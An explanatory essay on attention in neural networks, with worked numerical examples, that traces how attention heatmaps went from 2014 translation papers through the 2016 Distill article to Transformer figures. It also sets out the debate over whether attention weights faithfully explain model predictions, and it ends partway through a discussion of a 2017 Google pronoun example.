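# Attention visualizations as teaching tools, and the debate over attention weights as explanations

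## What attention computes and what a heatmap of it shows

Attention is a step in a neural network that takes a weighted average of information from several positions in an input, such as the words of a sentence or the regions of an image. The network represents each position as a vector, a list of numbers, and computes a non-negative attention weight for it. The weights sum to one. The Transformer, the standard architecture for large language models, repeats this step many times to make a prediction from a text.

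There is one weight per position, so the weights are easy to draw. A heatmap shows them as colour or line thickness over the words or image regions. Researchers print heatmaps in papers, teachers use them to introduce the Transformer, and developers consult them to find out what a model did with its input. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about that last use. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the attention calculation, which a small example with three positions can show.

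### One attention step

Suppose a network is processing one position in a text and can draw information from three. The position being processed has a vector called a query. Each of the three has a key, a vector that the network compares with the query, and a value, a vector that it passes on in proportion to the match. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes query, key and value as three roles that one input vector plays. A Transformer produces them by multiplying the input vector by three different matrices learned in training. The translation network in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) had a simpler arrangement, with a single vector for each source word serving as both key and value.

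Comparing a query q with a key k gives a score. Bahdanau and his co-authors used what later writers call additive scoring:

score(q, k) = u · tanh(W₁k + W₂q)

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, u is a learned vector, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The whole expression is a small neural network that trains together with the rest of the model. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, used scaled dot-product scoring instead:

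score(q, k) = (q · k) / √d

The dot product q · k multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and d is how many numbers each vector contains. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. If the numbers in q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with 64 numbers per vector a typical score before the division would be about 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when scores are this large, small changes in them barely affect the output of the next operation, which leaves very small gradients for training.

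That next operation is softmax, which turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights for one query form its attention distribution. The output of the step is the average of the values under those weights:

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the positions have values (0.1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1), the rest of the network receives only the weighted sum from this step, which is 0.67 × (0.1, 0) + 0.24 × (2, 1) + 0.09 × (0, 1), or about (0.56, 0.33) if one rounds only at the end.

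Softmax responds only to differences between scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, so a weight of 0.67 means that position 1 matched the query better than the other two did, but not necessarily that it matched well. No weight is ever exactly zero, and the weights add up to one even when no position holds anything useful. With 64 numbers per vector, scaling divides the raw dot products by 8, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 come from dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Without scaling, softmax would give position 1 a weight above 0.999.

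### From weights to a picture

A heatmap of the example is a single row of three cells. If darker shading means a larger weight, the first cell is dark, the second fairly pale and the third almost blank. A full heatmap has one such row for every query. In the heatmaps that Bahdanau and colleagues published, each row represents a word of the French translation and each column a word of the English source. Their shading is reversed, from black for 0 to white for 1.

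In some current models, not every layer produces such a row. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of designs up to September 2026, describes sparse attention, which scores only some of the earlier positions, and linear attention, which folds the earlier text into a running summary. Linear attention keeps no separate entry for each earlier word, so it has no ready-made list of weights to draw. The high-performing open-weight models compared in the survey still use direct retrieval from individual positions, so the row of weights is still part of how such models work.

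The row contains only the weights. Changing the second value in the example from (2, 1) to (−2, −1) moves the output from (0.56, 0.33) to (−0.42, −0.15) but leaves the heatmap the same. The heatmap also doesn't show that position 1, which has the darkest cell, adds less to the output than either of the other positions because its value is so small.

A heatmap also omits everything that happens after the averaging. In a simple text classifier like those in the 2019 dispute, one more layer turns the averaged vector into a prediction. A Transformer instead adds the position's previous vector back to the attention output, sends the sum through a feed-forward layer (a small network that treats each position separately), and passes the result to the next layer, where attention starts again. Each layer also runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. A single heatmap covers one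 head in one layer, and Transformers usually have 12 to 96 layers, or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin.

### Words, positions and hidden states

The columns of a heatmap are labeled with words, but the vectors being averaged usually contain information from more than one word. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate why with two sentences: "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and the same sentence ending in "wide". The word "it" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but it enters the network as the same vector both times. To be useful later, that vector has to take in information from the surrounding words. This process is called contextualization, and the resulting vector is a hidden state.

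How much information a hidden state can include depends on the direction in which the model reads. A model that reads only from left to right has not reached "tired" or "wide" when it processes "it", so its hidden state at "it" is identical in the two sentences. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that this hidden state may hold aspects of both the chicken and the road, and their sample heatmap row for "it" has dark cells at both nouns. A model that reads in both directions can also include information from the last word in the hidden state at "it". Bahdanau and colleagues used a network whose encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) works this way. They describe each of its hidden states as containing information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the nearby words.

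Suppose that a later attention step puts a weight of 0.67 on the column labelled "it". The step may well be fetching information about the chicken, because the label shows the input word at that position, while the weight multiplies the vector that earlier steps have since changed. The original figure caption describes each pixel as the weight of the "annotation" of a source word, the 2014 term for a hidden state, but readers tend to take it as the weight of the word itself. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and suspected that this was because the weights are computed over hidden states but displayed over the original words.

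The amount of mixing varies. A hidden state that draws strongly on its own neighbourhood still carries much information about the word in its label, and the Transformer preserves some of the original word by adding each position's previous vector back in. But the link to the original word weakens with depth. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) found that by the middle layers of Transformer language models, a position's hidden state had lost much of its similarity to the original word vector, though the paper gives no figure for the drop.

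### Measuring importance without attention

Checking whether heavily weighted words are important requires a measure of importance that does not come from the attention weights. Feature importance is a score for how much an input affects the output, and two ways of computing it recur throughout the debate.

The gradient method asks how fast the output changes when one nudges the input slightly. For an output f and the vector xᵢ of word i, it takes the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ and reduces it to a single size. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while doing so, so that their gradients show the effect of changing a word without any accompanying change in attention. The leave-one-out method deletes word i, runs the model again and records the difference:

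importance of word i = size of f(x) − f(x without word i)

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish two measures based on gradients. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input would change the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input vector gives what they call saliency, an estimate of how much this particular input contributed to the output. A model can be highly sensitive at a position where the input vector is close to zero.

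The three-position example shows how far such measures can diverge. We treat the three values as the inputs and assume that the rest of the network adds the two numbers of the output, giving a final answer of 0.89.

| Position | Attention weight | Gradient, weights held fixed | Gradient × vector | Change in answer when left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.07 | +1.57 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.73 | −0.68 |
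| 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

The gradient matches the attention weight exactly, because each number in a value is multiplied by that position's weight on its way to the answer. This holds only when the vectors come directly from the words. Once an encoder has mixed the words, the gradient for one word runs through every hidden state that the word influenced, and it may no longer match the weight in that word's column.

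Multiplying by the vector moves position 2 to the top of the ranking and position 1 to the bottom. Leaving out one position at a time puts position 1 back on top, mostly because it had kept weight away from position 2, not because of its value. When position 1 is removed, softmax shares its weight among the remaining positions, so the weight on position 2 rises from 0.24 to 0.73 and the answer rises from 0.89 to 2.46.

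So the alternative measures are not a gold standard, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge of their own. Bastings and Filippova point out that deleting a word may also produce a sentence unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may then change because the input is strange, regardless of how important the missing word was.

### Three questions a reader may put to a heatmap

People look at heatmaps hoping to learn different things, such as where the network read information from, how much each word mattered to the output, or why the model answered as it did.

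A heatmap directly shows which positions one head read information from at one step. In the example, the head computed an average in which position 1 had two thirds of the weight.

How much a word mattered depends on the whole computation from the input to the final output. Bastings and Filippova argue that gradients and deletion are better suited to measuring this than an attention weight, which reflects a single point in the computation, where the vectors may already mix information from several words. They see no good reason to prefer attention when a developer wants to rank input words by importance.

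Explaining why a model gave its answer takes more than ranking words by importance. In the phrase "not bad", for example, a list with one score per word cannot show that "not" reverses "bad". The same problem comes up in automated fact-checking, where a name in the claim matters because it matches a name in the evidence. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore also examines explanations that score pairs of words or phrases. Jain and Wallace ask whether attention weights indicate why a model made its prediction, but Bastings and Filippova observe that the 2019 studies in practice treated an explanation as something that identifies the most important input words. Results about importance are good evidence of how much each word mattered, but weaker evidence of why.

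An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model used to reach its output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that displays a heatmap next to each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who trust the answers with nicer-looking heatmaps will make better decisions, although none of the heatmaps reflects how the model reached its answer. Human approval, and even improved human performance, therefore cannot establish that a heatmap is faithful. Researchers have to test the model itself, for instance by erasing the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes. But as Sun notes, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of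 faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions.

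## 2014 to 2016: from figures in research papers to the Distill article

Attention heatmaps began in machine translation, where researchers already drew diagrams of word alignment, the correspondence between words in a translation and words in the source. The phrase-based systems that preceded neural networks built each output phrase from a particular source phrase, so every translation came with an alignment. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, describes such an alignment as an explanation of the translation because it links each output phrase to the source sentence. Early neural systems provided no such links. An encoder compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a second network, the decoder, wrote the translation from that vector alone.

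### The alignment matrix of 2014

Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to remove this bottleneck. Their encoder keeps a vector for every source word, and the decoder computes a new weighted average of these vectors before writing each word. When they trained both designs on English–French sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. The older design deteriorated sharply on long sentences, but the new one held up even at 50 words or more.

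Later in the paper, the authors use four heatmaps to inspect what the network had learned. Each shows one sentence and its translation. The authors describe one sentence as arbitrary. They drew the other three at random from test sentences that had 10 to 20 words and no unknown vocabulary.

Most of the bright cells lie on the diagonal because English and French word order largely agree, but the off-diagonal cells are more interesting. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", the row for "zone" is brightest at "Area", and the next two rows are brightest at "Economic" and then "European". In another sample, "the man" becomes "l'homme", and the row for "l'" has weight on both English words. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that this is useful, since the French article could be "le", "la", "les" or "l'" depending on the word that follows.

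They call the matrices an intuitive way to inspect alignment, and say they show which source positions were "considered more important" when the network generated a word. They judged the quality of the alignments themselves, from a few sentences, and did not score the matrices against alignments made by people.

"Important" also needs some care, because the decoder computes each row before it selects a word, using its current state as the query. The row labelled "zone" therefore shows where the network drew information from to produce its next word, which turned out to be "zone". That choice also depends on the decoder's previous state and the French word it has just produced. After "zone économique", "européenne" may already be fairly likely, but the matrix doesn't show that influence because its columns represent only source words.

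### Overlays on photographs

A few months later, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the method to image captions in *Show, Attend and Tell*. A convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, converts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 positions, each with a vector of 512 numbers. Before writing each word of the caption, a decoder assigns a weight to each of the 196 positions and takes the weighted average of their vectors. To show the weights, the researchers enlarged the grid by a factor of sixteen, blurred it and laid it over the photograph, with white patches marking the positions with large weights. They underlined the corresponding word in the caption.

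The result looks like a soft spotlight on an object partly because of how the overlay is drawn. The model has only 196 weights, one for each grid position, and no outlines. Each position covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels in the overlay, but its vector draws on a larger area of the photograph, and Xu and colleagues note that these areas overlap heavily. This is the same difficulty as with word labels, because a bright patch over an object marks a vector that also contains information about the object's surroundings.

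Two parts of the model affect how to read the overlays. During training, a penalty encouraged the weights at each image position to add up to about one over the whole caption, so that the model would cover every part of the photograph at some point. Some brightness in the background may therefore come from the penalty. The model also multiplies the averaged vector by a number between 0 and 1, computed separately for each word. When that number is close to 0, the decoder receives almost nothing from the image, but the overlay looks just as bright because it shows the weights before the multiplication.

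Xu and colleagues also built a "hard" version, which picks a single position at random, with the weights as probabilities, and passes on only that position's vector. Saying that this model looks at one place for each word is much closer to the literal truth. But random picking blocks the ordinary way of computing gradients, so the researchers had to train the model with a method from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries an action and learns from the reward.

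Their claims for the pictures go further than those in the translation paper. They write that the model learns to "fix its gaze" on salient objects, that one can visualize what it "sees" (the quotation marks are theirs), and that its alignments correspond very strongly with human intuition. They also suggest that the overlays give an intuition for why the model made a mistake. One of their examples is a photograph captioned "A woman holding a clock in her hand". The hard version described the same photograph as a woman with a donut.

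An overlay can help with such a case. If the bright patch for "clock" covers the object in the woman's hand, the model used the right region but misidentified the object, whereas a patch on the wall behind her would suggest a different fault. But the patch doesn't show which feature of the object led to "clock", and Xu and colleagues did not alter the bright regions to see whether the captions changed.

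### Checking the matrix against word alignments

The translation matrices were easier to check because programs for aligning words already existed. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) ran one such program, fast-align, on the input and output of translation models released by the University of Edinburgh. They then measured how often the source word with the largest attention weight matched fast-align's alignment, and how much of the total weight fell on the source words that fast-align had aligned to the output word.

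| Translation direction | Largest weight matches fast-align | Share of weight on fast-align's choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In the German-to-English sentence that Koehn and Knowles print, all the bright cells appear to be one position off, although the translation was good. They knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift. They call this language direction an outlier, though they had seen equally large divergence under other data conditions. Fast-align also makes mistakes, but these can hardly explain a gap between 15% and more than 70%.

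Because the encoder mixes the words, the decoder may be able to get the information it uses to translate a word from one position along. This could explain why the German–English matrix, taken at face value, suggests that the model translates each word from its neighbour. Koehn and Knowles mention the mixing but do not offer it as the cause of the shift.

The shift doesn't seem to be inherent in translating from German to English. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, trained two German-to-English models and compared their attention with human alignments of 508 sentences. The error rate, counting only the most heavily weighted word, was 0.60 for a simple model and 0.37 for one that feeds the result of each attention step into the next. The second rate was close to the 0.31 of GIZA++, another conventional aligner. So two models trained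 on the same data can produce quite different attention matrices.

Ghader and Monz also asked whether departures from the human alignment were errors. They split the results by part of speech and found that the mismatch was almost twice as large for verbs as for nouns, yet the model was better at predicting verbs. Mismatch tended to go with poor prediction for nouns, but the correlation was low for verbs. Koehn and Knowles had suggested that a model might spread its weight in this way because a verb's subject and object can help to settle which translation is right.

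A model can therefore work well even if its attention matrix looks wrong as an alignment. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a later tutorial, similarly concludes that attention captures some alignment along with other linguistic information. None of these comparisons measured whether the heavily weighted words mattered most to the prediction, a question that researchers began studying seriously in 2019.

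### A tutorial on where networks "look"

By then the pictures had long since appeared in teaching material. Denny Britz published the tutorial *Attention and Memory in Deep Learning and NLP* on the blog WildML in January 2016, and KDnuggets (2016), a site for data scientists, republished it under the same title that month. Britz calls the ability to "interpret and visualize what the model is doing" a big advantage of attention. The tutorial reprints a translation matrix and points out that the network attends to both words of "la Syrie" while producing "Syria". Britz writes that the overlays for image captioning let us interpret what the model is looking at. A heatmap from a question-answering system shows where the network "looks" for the answer.

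The same tutorial contains a good argument against taking this vocabulary literally. Human attention saves effort because a person who concentrates on one thing can neglect the rest. The network, however, has to compute a weight for every pair of input and output words, or 2,500 weights for a 50-word sentence with a 50-word translation. Britz describes this as examining everything in detail before deciding what to focus on. He therefore considers "attention" somewhat of a misnomer and prefers to think of the mechanism as memory access, in which the network retrieves a blend of everything it has stored. A system that predicts an approximate location and then examines only that location would be more like a person.

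A reader who thinks of the network as looking at its input will naturally ask what drew its attention to the highlighted part of a heatmap, while one who thinks of it as retrieving from memory has to ask what was stored at that position.

### Taking every option at once

On 8 September 2016, Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, published *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* in Distill, an online journal devoted to clear explanations of machine learning. The article covers networks that process a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. Olah and Carter start their explanation with memory. They argue that four recent additions to these networks all depend on one trick. The additions are an external memory, attention between two networks, a variable amount of computation per step, and the ability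 to call operations such as addition.

Each addition requires the network to make a choice, such as which memory slot to read. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts every parameter slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. That doesn't work for an all-or-nothing choice. If a network reads slot 1, a tiny change to its parameters will almost always leave it reading slot 1, so the error stays the same and gives no indication of whether slot 2 would have been better. Olah and Carter's solution is to have the network take every option and average the results. In their words, "we focus everywhere, just to different extents".

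A case with two slots shows how this helps. Suppose slot 1 holds the number 1, slot 2 holds 5, and the right answer is 4. With equal weights the network outputs 3. When softmax produces the weights, the effect of a small change in the score sᵢ of slot i is

∂output/∂sᵢ = αᵢ(vᵢ − output)

where αᵢ is the slot's weight and vᵢ its content. This is 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 1 for slot 2 and 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1 for slot 1. The output is too low, so training raises the score of slot 2 and lowers that of slot 1, until the weights reach 0.25 and 0.75 and the output is 4. At that point training stops, although the network has not settled on either slot. The weights in a heatmap are whatever made the average useful for the task, and nothing in this procedure requires them to amount to a clear choice.

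Olah and Carter contrasted attention with reinforcement learning, which takes one path at a fork and tries to learn from the result, whereas attention takes every path and then merges them. They also noted that because the network takes every option at every step, the computation grows with the size of the memory. They hoped for sparse attention that would access only part of the memory.

### Reading and writing a memory

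The article's first example is the Neural Turing Machine, which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, had introduced two years earlier. It couples a network, the controller, with a memory made up of a row of vectors. To read, the controller produces an attention distribution over the slots and receives the weighted sum of their contents. To write, it changes every slot a little:

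new content of slot i = (1 − αᵢ) × old content + αᵢ × value to be written

A slot with a weight of 0.9 is almost overwritten, and one with a weight of 0.01 hardly changes.

The most detailed diagram in the article shows how these weights are calculated, from the controller's query to the finished distribution, with a short caption at each stage. Blue marks memory entries similar to the query, and pink marks dissimilar ones. The diagram has no numbers, but the calculation can be illustrated with invented ones for a memory with four slots.

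| Stage | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of each slot to the query | 1.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights after softmax | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Final weights from the previous time step | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Interpolation: 20% new, 80% previous | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Shift: 90% moves one slot to the right, 10% stays | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
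| Sharpening: square each weight, then rescale | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

The first two stages are the usual attention calculation, which Olah and Carter call content-based attention. In the original design, the controller can also multiply the similarities by a positive number, which makes the resulting weights more or less concentrated.

Interpolation then mixes these weights with the ones from the previous time step. The controller sets the proportions with a number called a gate, which ranges from 0 (only the old weights) to 1 (only the new ones). In the example, the gate is 0.2.

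The shift moves the weights along the memory, and a weight that moves right from slot 4 re-enters at slot 1. The controller outputs a probability distribution over the possible moves. It rarely puts all the probability on one move, so each shift spreads the weights out a little. In the example, the largest weight falls from 0.70 to 0.64. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) describes how the weights dissipate further with repeated shifts. Sharpening counteracts this by raising every weight to a power and rescaling the results to sum to one.

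These stages let the controller search the memory by content, find a slot by content and then move to its neighbour, or keep moving from its previous position. In the example, slot 3 gets a weight of 0.87 because it lies next to the slot that the network used at the previous step, although it matches the query no better than slots 2 and 4. A large weight therefore shows that the network read from a slot, but the reason may be unrelated to the slot's contents.

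Another figure plots memory location against time for a network that has to store a sequence and then repeat it several times, and marks where the network writes and reads. Olah and Carter say that watching these positions helps us understand what the network is doing. The claim is quite strong for this task, because a network that stores items in successive slots and reads them back in order will leave diagonal trails that come close to showing the whole procedure. Unlike a translation matrix, which shows only reading, the figure also shows writing, so a reader can trace what went into a slot before the network read it.

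### Attention between two networks

The article then applies content-based attention to two networks. Network B produces the query, and network A's outputs replace the memory. In the caption of the first diagram, B "focuses on different information from network A at every step".

For translation, Olah and Carter redrew one of the 2014 matrices as an interactive diagram. In the labels preserved in a copy of their article on a Stanford course website, the sentence "the agreement on the European Economic Area was signed in August 1992" runs along one side, with a cell marked A at each word, and its French translation runs along the other, with a cell marked B at each word. A matrix has only words along its rows and columns. The diagram also shows a piece of the network between each word and the attention, which makes it easier to see that B reads what A has computed. The accompanying text is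 also precise about this, describing the first network as passing along "information about each word it sees".

The speech-recognition diagram has the same layout, with audio below network A and a letter-by-letter transcript about a woodchuck above network B. For image captioning, the article reuses a figure from Xu and colleagues. It describes the captioning network as focusing on the convolutional network's "interpretation of the relevant parts of the image", which is more careful than the original paper's description in terms of gaze.

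### Steps and operations as options

In the last two examples, the weights apply to something other than parts of an input. Adaptive Computation Time lets a network take several computation steps on one item of a sequence before moving to the next. A network cannot learn a whole number of steps by gradient descent, so it learns a distribution over steps and outputs the average of its states, weighted by that distribution.

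The weights come from a "halting neuron", which takes the current state and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that one can think of as the probability of stopping at that step. These halting values draw on a total budget of 1. Suppose they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.595, and the network stops once less than 0.01 of the budget remains. After three steps 0.005 is left, so the network stops and adds this remainder to the last step, which gives weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The article first shows the mechanism in one crowded diagram and then breaks it into parts, with the remaining budget shown along the top.

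Training adds a "ponder cost", a penalty on the amount of computation. A higher penalty pushes the network towards fewer steps, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate. The weights therefore depend on both the penalty the designer chose and how useful each step was. Strictly speaking, this network doesn't take every option either, because it never computes the steps after the stopping point.

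The Neural Programmer learns to write short programs, and its only supervision is the correct final answer. Olah and Carter begin with a simplified version that does arithmetic. At each step a controller assigns a probability to every available operation. The network runs them all and averages the outputs. Given 6 and 2, with probabilities of 0.7 for addition, 0.2 for multiplication and 0.1 for division, it would produce

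0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.3

No single operation on 6 and 2 in that list gives 8.3, because the number that goes on to the next step combines the results of all three. Addition contributes the most, so a chart of the probabilities would make it look as though the network is just adding.

The full model answers questions about tables, such as how many cities have more than a million inhabitants. Some of its operations select columns or cells instead of returning numbers, so the model averages only outputs of the same type. It also uses attention to refer to column names and to constants in the question, such as one million.

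### The comparison with human attention

Olah and Carter introduce attention between networks by comparing it to human behaviour. A person translating a sentence pays special attention to the current word, a person transcribing a recording listens closely to the current segment, and a person describing a room will "glance around" at the objects in it. Neural networks, they write, can "achieve this same behavior using attention". They use similar verbs throughout the article, describing networks as skimming audio and glancing at words. An attention distribution, in their words, describes how "we spread out the amount we care about different memory positions".

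One can read all this as convenient shorthand, since Olah and Carter define their terms as they go. The amount of caring is a weight in a sum, and to focus on something is to give it a larger weight. They never claim that the weights explain an output. They present attention as a way of making a choice trainable, they repeatedly say that one network reads the output of another, and the only insight they claim is into where a network reads and writes.

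The human examples also invite a stronger interpretation, that the brightest word in a heatmap is the reason for the output. When someone glances at a clock and then tells the time, an onlooker assumes that the clock supplied the answer, and a reader may make the same assumption about a heatmap. The article encourages this by referring to words "as they become relevant" and to "relevant parts" of an image. Both phrases presuppose that large weights fall on what is relevant, although training rewards only good outputs.

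On balance, the first reading is fairer to the text because the definitions and diagrams support it. But a beginner reads the examples of translating a sentence and describing a room before reaching the diagrams, and Olah and Carter don't say where the comparison with human attention fails. Britz called the name "attention" a misnomer because the mechanism has to take every option. Olah and Carter list the same property as a weakness, but because of the computation it requires.

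The comparison with human attention was common well before Distill and still is. Xu and colleagues began from the human visual system. *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, classifies their captioning model in terms borrowed from psychology, such as "divided" and "top-down" attention, and treats the image and the caption text as two senses. A popular article, KDnuggets' *Can Neural Networks Develop Attention?* (2019), starts with object-based and spatial attention in the brain and says that researchers created the techniques to "simulate" them. It then describes four models for recurrent networks from a Google paper, apparently Olah and Carter's. But Olah and Carter explain that attention averages over all the options because gradient descent requires it, which has little to do with simulating a brain.

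### In the classroom

Teachers took up the Distill article quickly. The Stanford copy is among the 2018 materials for CS379C, and another is in the notes folder of a machine-learning course at Northeastern University. A *Reading Assignment* (2018) for an introductory deep-learning course tells students to start with Britz's tutorial and the Distill article before moving on to research papers. Students on that course would have encountered both Britz's objection to the word "attention" and the article's freer use of it. These reading lists don't show what students came to believe about the pictures.

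Lecture slides show more clearly which parts of the article teachers passed on. Riedhammer, in *Attention and Augmented Neural Networks*, follows its order from memory to the Neural Programmer and keeps the central idea almost word for word: "In every step, read and write everywhere!" The slides on attention between networks also open with human tasks, including translation and transcription, before Riedhammer asks how to model this "attention" in a neural network. After examples from speech and images, Riedhammer states a "General Principle" that everything in a network has to be differentiable, so one should select all items at different weights instead of selecting a single item.

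## 2017 to 2019: picturing attention in Transformers

The networks in the Distill article read a sequence one item at a time, with attention as an addition. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues dropped the item-by-item reading in their translation network, the Transformer, where information passes between positions only through attention. A sentence that used to produce one heatmap now produced more than a hundred, so anyone printing a picture had to choose which heatmaps to show.

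### A layer with many heads

The 2014 translation network took its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder. The Transformer keeps this arrangement and adds self-attention, in which all three come from the same text. For each word of the source sentence, the network uses that word's query to compute a weight for every word in the sentence, including the word itself. In the decoder's self-attention, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The network enforces this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them weights of zero.

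Self-attention puts any two words one step apart, however long the sentence, and a computer can process all the positions at once. The drawback is that averaging blurs the result. If "it" needs information from both "animal" and "tired", a single attention distribution can supply only a blend of the two. The remedy is to run several heads side by side:

headᵢ = softmax(QᵢKᵢᵀ / √64) Vᵢ

output = join(head₁, head₂, …, head₈) W

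Head i uses three matrices of its own to compute Qᵢ, Kᵢ and Vᵢ, which hold the queries, keys and values for all positions. Each head returns 64 numbers per position. Joining the eight heads' results end to end gives 512 numbers, the size of a position's vector throughout the model, and the learned matrix W mixes them. When Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads and kept the amount of computation constant, the model scored 24.9 BLEU with one head, 25.8 with eight and 25.4 with 32.

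The model then adds the position's previous vector to this output, a shortcut called a residual connection, and rescales the sum. Next, a feed-forward network expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. A second residual connection adds the network's input to its output.

The attention step in an encoder layer has four matrices of 512 by 512, or about 1.05 million learned numbers. The feed-forward network has two matrices of 512 by 2,048, or about 2.1 million. So roughly two thirds of the layer's learned numbers are in the feed-forward network, which has no attention weights.

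### Counting the heatmaps

The base model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers. Each encoder layer has one set of eight attention heads, and each decoder layer has two, one for the translation so far and one for the source sentence. That makes 18 sets of eight, or 144 heatmaps for one sentence and its translation.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, reads a text in both directions and produces hidden states that can be used for other tasks. LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, reads from left to right and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

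| Model | Sets of heads × heads per set | Heatmaps for one input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation network of 2014 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Base Transformer, 2017 | 18 × 8 | 144 |
| BERT-Large | 24 × 16 | 384 |
| LLaMA with 13 billion parameters | 40 × 40 | 1,600 |

In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a talk looking back on the 2019 dispute in which they took opposite sides, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) count each row of a heatmap separately because each row is its own attention distribution. For a text of 100 tokens, the LLaMA model produces 40 × 40, or 1,600, heatmaps of 100 rows each, which gives 160,000 patterns that someone could study. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so each heatmap contains 5,050 weights, and all 1,600 contain about eight million.

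The classifiers in the 2019 experiments had one layer, one query and one head, so they produced a single attention distribution for the whole text. Jain and Wiegreffe mention a shortcut for getting a similar distribution from BERT, which combines the last layer's heads and uses only the row for a marker that BERT places at the start of every text. This gives one weight per token, but it leaves out every earlier layer, and the vectors it weights have been through the most mixing.

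### The figures in the 2017 paper

Vaswani and colleagues write that self-attention could make models more interpretable as a "side benefit", and they support this with pictures in an appendix. Llion Jones, one of the eight authors, was responsible for the visualizations. Each picture shows a sentence twice, with lines joining words in one copy to words in the other. The colour of a line marks the attention head, and its strength marks the attention weight.

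All the examples come from layer 5 of the encoder's six layers. One shows only the lines from "making", which several heads link to "more difficult", the words that complete the phrase later in the sentence. Another shows two heads "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means working out what a word such as "its" refers to. The third shows two heads whose lines seem to follow the structure of the sentence.

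Some of the captions use cautious words, such as "apparently" and "seems". But the last caption and the main text both state that the heads clearly learned "to perform different tasks". The figures show that heads in the same layer distribute their weights differently. Naming a head's task is a larger claim, because the head would have to do the same thing in other sentences, and the appendix has only a few sentences.

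"Attention Is All You Need" gives no rule for choosing the sentences, layer or heads in its figures. By contrast, Bahdanau and colleagues drew three of their four sentences at random, and their model produced only one attention matrix per sentence. Showing only the lines from "making" keeps the figure readable, but it doesn't show what the same heads do at the other words.

### A pronoun with two candidates

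The best-known attention picture comes from *Transformer*, a Google blog post of August 2017 (Uszkoreit, 2017). The post uses the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired" and a second version ending in "wide". The last word determines whether "it" refers to the animal or the street. These nouns have different genders in French, so a translator has to know which one is meant. Uszkoreit says he chose the example because such pronouns were notoriously difficult for translation systems. Google Translate did not translate both sentences correctly at the time, but the Transformer did.

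The picture shows the attention distribution for "it" in one of the eight heads, between the fifth and sixth encoder layers. The head attends more to "animal" when the sentence contains "tired" and more to "street" when it contains "wide". Uszkoreit writes that this "sheds some light on how the network made the decision".

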